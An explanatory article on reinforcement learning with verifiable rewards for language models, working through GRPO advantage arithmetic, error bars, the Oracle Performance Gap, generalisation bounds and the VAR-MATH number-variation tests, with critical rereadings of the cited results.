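# How language models trained by reinforcement learning fail to generalise, and how stress tests reveal it

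## What does reinforcement learning do to a language model, and what would count as generalising?

A large language model writes text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. A neural network computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, and the next token is drawn according to those probabilities. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, then train it again for particular uses. Reinforcement learning is one method for this later stage. The model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make well-graded attempts more probable. When the scorer is a program that can check an answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

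RLVR has raised some scores a great deal. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call RLVR a dominant method for reasoning-heavy work and add that how well the resulting models generalise "remains poorly understood". A model generalises if it does well on problems that differ from its training problems. To learn much from a score, researchers must first decide how different those problems should be and what to compare the score with.

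### How the training works

An RLVR training set is a list of questions, each with its own checker. In the training loop that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the algorithm prompts the model with a question from the list. The model writes several answers, which differ because each token is drawn at random. The checker returns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the answers that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely, and repeats the process with more questions.

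The checkers can be very simple. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR in reporting on a family of open models, used about 30,000 prompts. For grade-school word problems, its checker took the final number from the model's text and compared it with the known answer. For instructions with a testable condition, a small function checked whether the text met it. DeepSeek asked for mathematical answers in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and ran competition code against prepared test cases. It also gave some reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

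None of these checkers assesses the reasoning, so a muddled argument that reaches the right number gets the same reward as a sound one. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained, hypothesising that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. The usual 1-or-0 reward also doesn't penalise guessing, so, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) points out, a model does better to guess when it is uncertain.

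The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on finished answers, often with worked solutions written by a person or a stronger model, by raising the probability of each token in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both methods with one formula. For each token in an answer, it takes the change to the model that would make that token more likely and multiplies it by a coefficient. The update is the sum of these terms. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In reinforcement learning, the current model generates the text and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be negative.

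SFT can show a model a solution that it would never have produced, while a single RLVR update can only reweight what the model has just written. However, RLVR also uses wrong answers, which plain imitation of correct solutions does not. Developers often use both methods. The *Tulu 3* models went through SFT and preference training before RLVR, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with no SFT beforehand.

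### One update by hand

The coefficient needs a rule. Most current RLVR systems, according to Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, take theirs from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or one of its variants. GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath*, where a second neural network supplied the rewards instead of a program, but the arithmetic is the same either way. It grades on a curve. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the result, called the advantage, as the value of an answer relative to its peers from the same prompt:

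advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, sampled five answers per question, which is a convenient number to work through. Suppose two of the five are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.4. The squared distances from the mean are 0.36 for each right answer and 0.16 for each wrong one, 1.2 in total. Dividing by five gives a variance of 0.24, whose square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.49. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.6 ÷ 0.49, or about +1.22, and each wrong answer one of −0.4 ÷ 0.49, or about −0.82. (Some software divides by four instead of five at the variance step and gets +1.10 and −0.73. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

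Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The algorithm therefore raises the probability of each token in the two right answers with a weight of 1.22 and lowers that of each token in the three wrong ones with a weight of 0.82, even when the token belongs to a bad step in a right answer or a good step in a wrong one. To limit how far the model moves, the algorithm removes the incentive to change an answer's probability beyond a set ratio in one round, and applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

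The weights depend on how rare success was. If only one of the five answers had been right, it would have received a weight of +2 and the four wrong ones −0.5 each.

If all five answers are right, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the division still works.) Five wrong answers also give zeros. In both cases the model learns nothing from the question, and only the penalty for drift still affects it. If the model solves a question with probability p, Plyusov and colleagues give the probability that a group of N answers contains both right and wrong ones as 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. For groups of five, that is 94% when p is 0.5, but only 23% when p is 0.95 or 0.05. A model will therefore learn very little from problems that are far too easy or far too hard for it, however many there are.

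### What a score measures

The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right. Since a single draw is noisy, researchers often sample many answers and average. DeepSeek drew 64 per problem for AIME. (Pass@k, a related measure, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right.)

Researchers train on one part of a benchmark and test on another. MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, both come with such a split. The split is meant to stop a model from scoring well by remembering answers, but it fails if the model's earlier training text included test problems. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from its training data because they overlapped with test material, and acknowledged that its filter, which looks for matching runs of words, could not catch paraphrases. Even without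 any overlap, the two parts of MATH share their sources, format and range of topics, so a good test score shows only that a model can solve new problems of a familiar kind.

To measure what reinforcement learning adds, we need the model's score before training as well as after. The baseline is the untuned model, meaning the model as it was before the reinforcement learning under study. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its score on the MATH test problems rose from 68.8% to 74.0%. Without the baseline, a reader might credit reinforcement learning with much more than this 5.2-point gain. An untuned model may still have had other kinds of training. This one had already been trained by Alibaba to follow instructions, while the baseline in another study may have had much less training.

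Problems are in-domain if they are of the same kind as the training problems, and out-of-domain otherwise. The distinction is partly subjective. *DeepSeekMath* trained on questions related to GSM8K and MATH, and counted those two benchmarks as in-domain and all others as out-of-domain, including tests of school mathematics in Chinese. A reader who expects "out-of-domain" to mean subjects such as law or chemistry would overestimate what its out-of-domain results show.

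### Ways to change a problem

Any difference between training and test problems is a distribution shift. In a stress test, researchers create a shift deliberately by changing a chosen feature of the problems, then check whether performance holds. Chen and colleagues used three kinds of change.

Their distribution test changes what the problems are about and how they are worded. For example, one might train a model on very similar mathematics problems and test it on problems with very different wording and content. In the difficulty test, the training problems might need one or two applications of a basic formula, while the test problems require a proof from first principles. The counterfactual test changes a rule. For example, a problem says that a car travels 120 km in 2 hours, in a world where average speed is time divided by distance. The right answer is 1/60, and a model that answers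 60 has used the ordinary rule instead of the stated one.

"Counterfactual" has another meaning in this literature. The car problem has a contrary premise, a false rule that the model is asked to apply. A causal counterfactual asks how an observed case would have turned out if one thing had been different. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) builds such questions from short programs with a hidden input. One program takes a visible number x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. When x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. When x is above 15, it returns x + r if r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. Suppose a run with x = 10 returned −4. What would the same run have returned with x = 20? To answer, one has to infer from the −4 that r was 6, change x to 20 and recompute, which gives 6 × 20 = 120.

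The car problem states all its conditions, so the model has nothing to infer. Vashishtha and colleagues object to calling such problems counterfactual in the causal sense, since a model can solve them by ordinary forward calculation from the stated conditions. They also grant that many researchers who use the word loosely never meant to study causation. A contrary premise is still a fair test of whether a model follows a stated rule against habit. But a model could fail one kind of test and pass the other, so a result about "counterfactual reasoning" means little unless readers know which kind was used.

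### How much of a difference is chance

Stress tests are often small, because someone has to build the altered problems or sort them into narrow bins. A different selection of problems would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For right-or-wrong problems, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

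where p is the share of problems solved and n the number of problems. At p = 0.5 and n = 80, this is the square root of 0.25 ÷ 80, about 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. With 40 problems it is 7.9 points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way, so a model that scores 50% on 40 problems could plausibly have a true level anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Halving the error takes four times as many problems.

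These sizes occur in practice. Chen and colleagues put 80 problems in each bin of their distribution test, and the scores by level in one of their difficulty tests move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems per level. DeepSeek's model occasionally did slightly worse on the easiest MATH problems than on harder ones because the 500-problem test set had only 43 at the easiest level, and the model failed to solve one or two of them.

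Sampling more answers to the same problems reduces the random error from what the model happens to write, but not the error from which problems the test happens to contain. Zhu and colleagues separate these two errors mathematically, and with enough sampled answers the choice of problems accounts for most of the error. Chen and colleagues report 74.0% on MATH with a margin of ±0.39 points, but that margin comes from ten repeated runs on the same test, so it covers only the error from sampling answers.

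The difference between two models' scores includes the sampling error in each. If each model scores near 50% on 80 problems, and the two sets of problems are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 7.9 points. It is smaller when both models answer the same problems, because models tend to find the same ones hard. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls back to 5.6 points by Miller's formula.

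### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose an untuned model scores 60% on ordinary problems and 40% on altered ones, and that after RLVR it scores 75% and 45%. One could report that the trained model falls by 30 points when the problems change, which sounds like a serious failure of the training. One could equally report that the training improved the model on both tests. At least three different claims are in play here:

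- The trained model does badly on the changed test. This is true: it gets 45%.
- It does worse there than the untuned model. This is false, since it gained 5 points.
- Its gain is smaller there than in-domain. This is true, 5 points against 15.

Only the comparisons with the untuned model show the effect of the training. A low score alone may reflect a weakness the model already had, or problems that are harder or faulty. In the example, 20 of the 30 points were already missing before reinforcement learning.

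Real results are less tidy. These are some of the scores that *Tulu 3* gives for its 8-billion-parameter model just before and just after RLVR:

| Benchmark | In RLVR training? | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | +3.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | yes | 42.0 | 43.7 | +1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | yes | 81.1 | 82.4 | +1.3 |
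| HumanEval+ (programming) | no | 78.6 | 79.2 | +0.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | no | 68.7 | 68.2 | −0.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | no | 56.1 | 55.0 | −1.1 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | no | 87.2 | 85.5 | −1.7 |

MATH has the lowest score in the table even though it was in the training and improved, so a low score is not evidence of failed transfer. The gains are smaller on tests outside the training than on those in it, which supports the third claim for this model. Selection may explain some of this difference, because the developers kept the version that did best on MATH and IFEval. The evidence that training did harm is weaker, because the drops are small. The gain on HumanEval+ is also small, at about one problem out of 164.

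A gain can also be smaller because the model already scored near the test's ceiling. The 70-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model scored 93.5% on GSM8K both before and after RLVR, and its developers gave this explanation for the lack of improvement. If another study had used GSM8K as its out-of-domain test, readers might have mistaken the same result for a failure to generalise.

Claims about gains need more data than claims about scores, because a gain is the difference between two noisy scores, and comparing gains means taking the difference between two such differences. With 80 separate problems in each of two bins, scores near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the standard error of that comparison is about 7.9 points. A gain would have to shrink by more than 15 points from one bin to the other for chance to be an unlikely explanation of a single comparison.

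Chen and colleagues report the trained model's gain or loss against the untuned model in every bin of their distribution test, so that test can provide evidence, within those margins, of whether training did harm or its gains shrank. For their contrary-premise test, they report only the trained models' results on ordinary and altered problems. We can tell from those results that the trained models did badly, but not whether reinforcement learning had anything to do with it.

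## Why can a high score on unseen test problems hide a weakness?

Researchers normally keep test problems out of training. Chen and colleagues (October 2025; published in Findings of ACL, July 2026) deliberately broke this rule. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems. The two copies scored almost the same on the test. Chen and colleagues concluded that success on unseen problems is no longer enough to show that a model trained by reinforcement learning generalises.

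The scores could match because the training problems taught the model everything the test requires, or because practising on the test problems taught it very little.

### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen and colleagues call the test-trained model the oracle, since they intend it to show the best score within reach. They define the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) as

OPG = (test-trained score − normally trained score) ÷ test-trained score

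where both scores are pass@1 on the test problems. On MATH, the normally trained 7B model (one with about 7 billion parameters) scored 74.04% and the test-trained one 74.00%. The OPG is therefore (74.00 − 74.04) ÷ 74.00, or −0.05%. Both kinds of training added about 5.2 points to the untuned score, and practising on the very problems in the test made no visible difference.

A more familiar check for overfitting compares one model's score on its training problems with its score on the test problems. That comparison is misleading if one set is harder. The OPG avoids this problem because it scores both models on the same test.

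The main experiments used the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct and four benchmarks. Besides MATH and GSM8K, these were DeepScaler, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems that Chen and colleagues compiled from competitions and other sources, and HeadQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical board exams. GRPO sampled five answers to each problem and went through the data five times. Chen and colleagues then ran each trained model through the test ten times and averaged the scores. They also trained models on parts of each training set. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

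| Benchmark | Size | Untuned | Trained on 10% of training set | Trained on whole training set | Trained on test set | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 63.88 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00 |
| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 73.64 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 82.95 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 88.76 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 34.12 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77 |
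| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 42.05 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 |
| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 62.98 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49 |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 72.94 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 |

Every gap is about 1% or smaller. For MATH at 7B, the difference between the two trained models has a combined margin of error of about ±0.8 points, so the data rule out a large advantage from practising on the test but not a half-point advantage. The margins also leave out variation between training runs. Measuring that variation requires repeated training, as *GlyphBench* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on a range of reasoning tasks and games, notes about its own error bars.

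They repeated the comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and with Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta. They added HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles; MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions; and LogiQA, which tests logic. They also changed the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The gap is never above 1.6% in these 16 comparisons, but the test-trained model is slightly ahead in all of them. That would be unlikely if training on the test made no difference, so it seems to give a small advantage.

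No other paper appears to use the OPG by name. Wang, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025). They found that adding benchmark questions to a short GRPO run made no significant difference compared with clean training.

### What a small gap can show

Chen and colleagues attribute the small gaps to "structural redundancy" in the benchmarks. They argue that if training on the test problems gives no advantage, the test can't distinguish a model that generalises from one that matches familiar patterns. Their label for a large OPG, "effective generalization", is confusing because a large gap means that the normally trained model scores well below the test-trained one. The label describes the benchmark, which would still pose a real challenge.

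A small OPG is what we would expect from a model that generalises well to new problems of the kind it trained on, so it is odd to treat one as bad news about generalisation. Similarly, if a student practises on last year's exam and then does as well on this year's as a classmate who had already seen it, the student has presumably learned what the exam covers.

A model can score highly on problems it has never seen because it was trained on hundreds much like them. It might still fail on other kinds of problem, just as the student might fail an exam on other material. The OPG can't reveal this weakness because both models are tested on the same familiar kind of problem. The paper's direct evidence comes from its other tests, which use problems with distant content, different difficulty or contrary premises.

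The small gap on MATH under GRPO must depend on GRPO as well as on the benchmark. With SFT in place of GRPO at 7B, the OPG was 34.58% on MATH, 36.04% on DeepScaler and 32.01% on HeadQA, but only 4.66% on GSM8K. On MATH, the SFT model trained on the test problems scored 22 points higher than the one trained on the training problems, so the training problems were not close enough substitutes to make seeing the test problems worthless.

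### Problems with the SFT comparison

Chen and colleagues present the SFT gaps as the normal pattern and reinforcement learning as the exception, but their SFT models did badly. On MATH, the untuned 7B model scored 68.80%. SFT on questions and answers alone lowered the score to 23.60%, and SFT on worked solutions from a teacher model lowered it to 42.00%. Even SFT on the test problems themselves lowered the score on those problems, to 64.20%.

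This makes the 34.58% gap hard to interpret. It compares the 64.20% with the 42.00% from worked solutions. Using the model trained on answers alone would have given a gap of 63%. Since SFT harmed the model in both cases, the gap may exist mainly because practising on the test problems made up for some of the harm. Across the four benchmarks and two model sizes, only one of the eight SFT models trained on test problems beat its untuned model, by about a point on DeepScaler. We can't tell from these runs how large the gap would be if SFT had worked well.

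On HeadQA, the SFT models trained on the test problems scored 54.96% at 3B and 52.24% at 7B, exactly the same as the untuned models. Two matches to two decimal places are unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since each score is an average over ten runs of sampled answers. Perhaps someone copied the untuned scores into the wrong column. If so, the reported SFT gaps on HeadQA, 25% and 32%, only measure how far the SFT models trained on the training problems scored below the untuned models.

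### How much can GRPO learn from a test problem?

Despite its name, the oracle may not know the answers, because GRPO only reweights the model's own attempts. With five attempts in each of five passes, the model tries each problem 25 times. If its chance of solving a problem stays at 2% throughout, the probability that all 25 attempts fail is 0.98^25, or about 60%. In that case, the oracle learns nothing from the problem.

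This suggests that the gaps may instead be small because GRPO mostly makes the model more reliable at things it could nearly do already. If so, almost any set of suitable problems would be enough. Training on the training problems would work as well as training on the test problems, and the test-trained score would not be a true ceiling.

The results from smaller training sets fit this explanation on three of the four benchmarks. With 10% of the MATH training problems, the 7B model reached 73.64%, a gain of 4.84 points, compared with 5.24 from the whole set. Training on 10% of the problems also gave 95% of the full gain on DeepScaler and 90% on HeadQA. The share was lower for the 3B model, at about 70% on MATH. If GRPO had been teaching the model much new mathematics, we would expect ten times as many problems to help more.

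*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that RLVR on a single problem can work as well as RLVR on thousands, and takes this as a sign that the model already had the ability. It is unclear how widely this result holds. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Mirage or Method?* about several surprising results of this kind.

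Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about the ceiling in *TTRL*. They trained models on test problems without using the correct answers. The model answered each problem many times, and the algorithm rewarded answers that matched the most common one. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH test problems, a 7B model trained this way did nearly as well as one rewarded for matching the correct answers. So access to the correct answers may add little, even when a model trains on the test itself.

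The same method raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-7B, the version without Alibaba's instruction training, from 60.5% to 80.5%. Chen and colleagues' oracle started from a higher score but reached only 74.00%. Zuo and colleagues sampled 640 answers per problem (64 in each of ten passes), compared with 25 for the oracle. The test problems were probably the same, because all the MATH scores in Chen and colleagues' main experiments are multiples of 0.02 percentage points, as ten runs over 500 problems would give. The comparison is rough because the models and test settings differ, but 74.00% doesn't look like the best score that training on these problems can achieve.

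The untuned model may also have been better than its measured score. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 75.5% on MATH and 91.6% on GSM8K. For the same model, Chen and colleagues measured 68.80% and 88.40% before reinforcement learning, and 74.04% and 91.72% after it. Their training therefore raised the model's scores roughly to those its developers had already reported. Differences in the prompt, the sampling settings or the test problems could explain some of the gap between the reported scores and the ones measured before training. Still, part of the gain may have come from the model adapting to the test conditions, which can raise scores on training problems and test problems equally.

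The HeadQA results also hint at this. The untuned 7B model did worse there than the smaller 3B model, which is unusual, and then gained 23 points from training. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) rescored the multiple-choice answers of four 7B models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, using a program that recognised answers wherever the models stated them. This removed 82% of the models' gain from training, which had mostly taught them to write answers where the original scoring programs could detect them. Those models started without instruction training, so the figure may not apply to HeadQA. But if formatting errors partly caused the 7B model's low starting score, practice on either set of questions would have fixed those errors.

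### Signs that GRPO does fit its training problems

The GSM8K results fit this rival explanation less well, because more data clearly helped. With 10% of the training set, the 3B model gained nothing and the 7B model gained only 0.36 points, compared with 3.32 from the whole set.

There is also an imbalance in the comparison. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems but only 1,319 test problems, so the normally trained model had more than five times as many to practise on. Chen and colleagues trained on parts of the training set to address this, and say that the gap stayed low at every size. One of those parts, 20% of the GSM8K training set, has about 1,500 problems, close to the size of the test set. This gives a fairer comparison:

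| GSM8K, in per cent | Untuned | 20% of training set (about 1,500 problems) | Test set (1,319 problems) | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 83.02 | 83.93 | 87.98 | 4.6 |
| 7B | 88.40 | 89.58 | 91.87 | 2.5 |

Gaps of 2.5% and 4.6% look small because the OPG divides by the whole score, and the untuned model already scored most of those points. Compared with the untuned model, the 7B model trained on the test gained 3.47 points, while the other 7B model gained 1.18. At 3B, the gains were 4.96 and 0.91 points. Training on the test itself therefore helped much more when the numbers of training problems were similar. These are single training runs, but the differences are several times the margins of error from sampling answers. The gap in the main comparison was probably near zero because the normally trained models had far more problems to learn from.

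Other results also suggest that reinforcement learning fits the particular problems it uses. In Chen and colleagues' difficulty test, a 7B model trained on the hardest problems scored 64% on them, while the untuned model scored 52% and models trained on easier problems scored at most 57%. The gap on MATH was 1.58% with a weak penalty for drift and 0.28% with a penalty 50 times as strong. This difference would be expected if the penalty limits how closely a model can fit its training problems. However, the main experiment used a penalty between these two and found no gap.

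Equal scores on training problems and unseen ones also do not prove that the model has not fitted to the training problems. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked trained models to solve each problem twice, the second time in a different way. They compared how the model's uncertainty rose and fell from token to token in the two solutions. The patterns were more alike for problems used in the reinforcement learning, as though the model had settled into one way of solving them.

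Each explanation seems only partly right. GRPO does fit its training problems to some extent, but with the amount of training used here, the effect was small enough for a larger training set to hide it. A stronger version of the experiment would use the same number of problems on both sides, train the oracle until its score stops rising, and report the gap as a share of the gain over the untuned model. The extra checks with DAPO, Llama and the other subjects lack untuned scores, so we can't calculate that share for them.

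The gap may also be small because the model's earlier training text contained the test problems, in which case both copies would have seen them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes public models that can write out entire test items. Chen and colleagues reject this explanation because their trained models did much better than the untuned ones, but a model that has seen a problem before can still get better at solving it.

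A new test from the same source can sometimes reveal a weakness that an old one missed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that different groups had trained from the same small DeepSeek model using reinforcement learning. Two of them improved modestly, most clearly on the 2024 AIME, but the gains did not carry over significantly to the 2025 AIME. The paper interprets this as overfitting to existing benchmarks. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the evidence is not strong, but it suggests that unseen problems can still be informative if they are recent enough.

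### What a statistical guarantee covers

A test score is only an estimate of how a model would do on other problems of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues derived a guarantee instead, called a generalisation bound. It takes the model's average score on its own training problems and subtracts a penalty. With a chosen level of confidence, the model's average score on new problems from the same distribution is at least what remains. For rewards of 0 or 1, the version they use in practice has

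penalty = √(ln(3/δ) ÷ 2m₀) + (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) ÷ 2m)

Here m is the number of training problems, m₀ the number of them used to measure the score, n the number of answers sampled for each, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. The most important quantity is C, the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model. Memorising the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems would take many bits. If a short description of the change reproduces a high training score, the model must have learned something more general than the individual answers.

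Ordinary reinforcement learning changes so many parameters that the size of the change cannot rule out memorised answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a teacher model with RLVR, then trained a student model to imitate it. Both started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The student could change only through 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. For mathematics, the complete change took 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte, which is too little to store the answers to the 456,285 training problems.

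Zhu and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 4,096 training problems and set δ to 0.05, for 95% confidence. The expression C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ) is then about 5,377. Dividing by 2m, or 912,570, and taking the square root gives 0.077, and multiplying by 1 + 1/√64 gives 0.086. Using 4,096 problems instead of the whole training set adds 0.022. The total penalty is about 0.109, or 10.9 percentage points. A student that scored 60% on the sampled training problems would therefore be guaranteed an average of at least about 49% on new ones.

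Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed scores were 6 to 11 points below the students' measured scores and 9 to 51 points above the untuned model's. This is good evidence that RLVR can improve performance beyond the training problems. It also makes the benign interpretation of a small OPG more plausible, since a model can do well on new problems of a familiar kind without memorising anything.

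The guarantee has limits. It applies only to the compressed students, which kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy, and not to the teachers. When Zhu and colleagues left the student's changes in a more standard form, the guarantee for the 4-billion-parameter model was too weak to be useful. The guarantee also concerns an average, so a model with a guaranteed score of 70% could still fail every problem of a type that makes up a tenth of the distribution. Finally, the proof assumes that the original model was fixed before anyone drew the training problems. The mathematics problems come from public collections, so Qwen3.5-4B may have been trained on some of them earlier, in which case this assumption does not quite hold.

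Most importantly for stress tests, the new problems must come from the same distribution as the training problems. Zhu and colleagues give a version for other distributions, but it requires a sample of problems from the new distribution and a way to check the answers. This version omits C from the formula because the sampled problems weren't used in training. With 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each, the penalty is only about 2.4 points. But this version is essentially an ordinary test with a margin of error, and it can't predict how a model will do on untested kinds of problem.

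*VeriBound* (2026) takes a different approach, with a bound for process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a solution. The bound includes a term for the divergence between the training and test tasks. Calculating the bound requires measuring this divergence, which again requires knowing what the test tasks will be.

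## Do the gains survive when only the numbers in a problem change?

If reinforcement learning fits a model to particular problems, the model might fail when their numbers change. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) tested this on competition mathematics in *VAR-MATH*. Scores fell, often by half or more, and the researchers concluded that some reinforcement learning methods "rely on superficial heuristics" tied to specific numbers.

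Their results don't support this conclusion well. Much of the fall comes from stricter scoring, and untuned models fall at least as far as most trained ones. The two trained models with a proper baseline kept 83% to 100% of their gains when the numbers changed.

### From a fixed problem to a template

One problem is to find the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. The region consists of four diamonds, each with an area of 2, so the answer is 8. Yao and colleagues replaced each 1 with a variable, which gives ||x| − a| + ||y| − a| ≤ a. Each diamond now has an area of 2a², so the answer is 8a², which is 32 when a is 2 and 72 when a is 3. A model that has only memorised the answer 8 will get these versions wrong.

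To build such a template, they first worked out how a problem's answer depends on its numbers. They then replaced some numbers with variables, chose the values each variable could take, derived a formula for the answer by hand and set rules for rounding. Sometimes one variable has to depend on another. In one problem, two cyclists ride towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour. The template varies the first speed and sets the second to 30 minus the first, which keeps the arithmetic simple. A program fills in the values before the model receives the problem.

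The problems come from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC23) and from the harder AIME of 2024 and 2025:

| Source | Original problems | Problems with a template | Questions in the altered test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 40 | 37 | 183 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 24 | 126 |
| AIME25 | 30 | 25 | 130 |

The problems without templates presumably stayed in the test unchanged. Each template supplies at most five variants, so the 24 templates for AIME24 can give only 120 questions, but the test has 126, and six problems have no template. The AIME25 total fits the same pattern (125 + 5). If the problems without templates are unchanged, a fifth of the AIME24 problems are the originals, and the average loss on the others is about a quarter larger than the loss in the reported scores.

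Some templates can't detect a memorised answer, because the answer stays the same when the numbers change. In one, a frog jumps along the number line, and the model must find the probability that it lands on 10. The answer is 1/2 for 10 and for every other number in the template's range. Three of the eleven templates in the paper's main list of examples have a constant answer.

In another template, the answer formula can conflict with the problem as written. A lottery player picks four numbers from {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 10}, and the template replaces only the final 10. Replacing it with 12 gives {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 12}. The formula assumes the set contains every whole number from 1 to 12 and gives 202. Read literally, the set still has ten members, so the answer is still 116, as in the original problem. The checker would mark 116 wrong, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had memorised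 it.

### Loose and strict scores

For the 7B and 32B models, Yao and colleagues collected 16 answers to each question. To compute a score, they drew one of the 16 at random for each variant and repeated the draw many times. Let c₁ be 1 if the drawn answer to the first variant is right and 0 if it is wrong, and so on for each of the K variants. The scores for one problem in one draw are

loose = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) ÷ K

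strict = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_K

The reported figures are averages over draws and problems. For each problem, the loose score is the model's average credit across the variants, while the strict score counts the problem only if the model answers every variant correctly. Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score because a model that understands a problem should solve every variant of it.

Requiring a model to solve every variant is a reasonable standard, but the paper compares this strict score with the ordinary score on the original problems, where the model needs only one right answer. A model with a 60% chance of solving any problem, whatever the numbers, would score 60% on both the original test and the loose measure, but its strict score with five variants would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. By the paper's method this is an 87% drop, although changing the numbers had no effect.

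The same arithmetic applies to Light-R1-7B-DS, which had a loose score of 75.8% on AMC23. If its chance of success is the same for all five variants of a problem, and also the same for every problem, its strict score should be 0.758⁵, or 25%. If it always solves some problems and never solves the others, its strict score should equal its loose score. The actual strict score was 54.9%, well between these two values, so ordinary inconsistency is enough to explain the gap between the loose and strict scores.

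Changing the numbers may still have made a difference. A model that always failed exactly one variant in five would score 80% on the loose measure and zero on the strict one. A simple control would be to ask the original question five times and require five right answers. The 16 answers to each original problem would have been enough, but the paper doesn't report this control.

### What happened to the scores

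Each cell below gives three scores in per cent: the original problems, then the loose and strict scores on the altered ones.

| Model | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B (untuned) | 36.9 / 22.7 / 2.0 | 10.8 / 7.9 / 3.2 | 4.8 / 3.2 / 0.0 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 58.3 / 49.9 / 28.9 | 15.8 / 13.4 / 4.3 | 10.0 / 7.4 / 1.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 61.4 / 52.2 / 33.6 | 23.8 / 20.4 / 8.5 | 12.5 / 11.5 / 2.9 |
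| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 / 54.4 / 36.8 | 34.0 / 22.3 / 12.8 | 9.2 / 8.4 / 1.2 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 / 72.0 / 57.0 | 41.5 / 39.0 / 23.9 | 24.0 / 23.4 / 15.0 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 / 75.8 / 54.9 | 40.8 / 40.6 / 23.8 | 32.7 / 30.3 / 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (untuned) | 33.4 / 27.4 / 3.1 | 8.8 / 7.9 / 2.3 | 3.5 / 2.8 / 0.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 / 85.7 / 69.8 | 51.7 / 50.9 / 29.8 | 37.3 / 32.2 / 21.2 |
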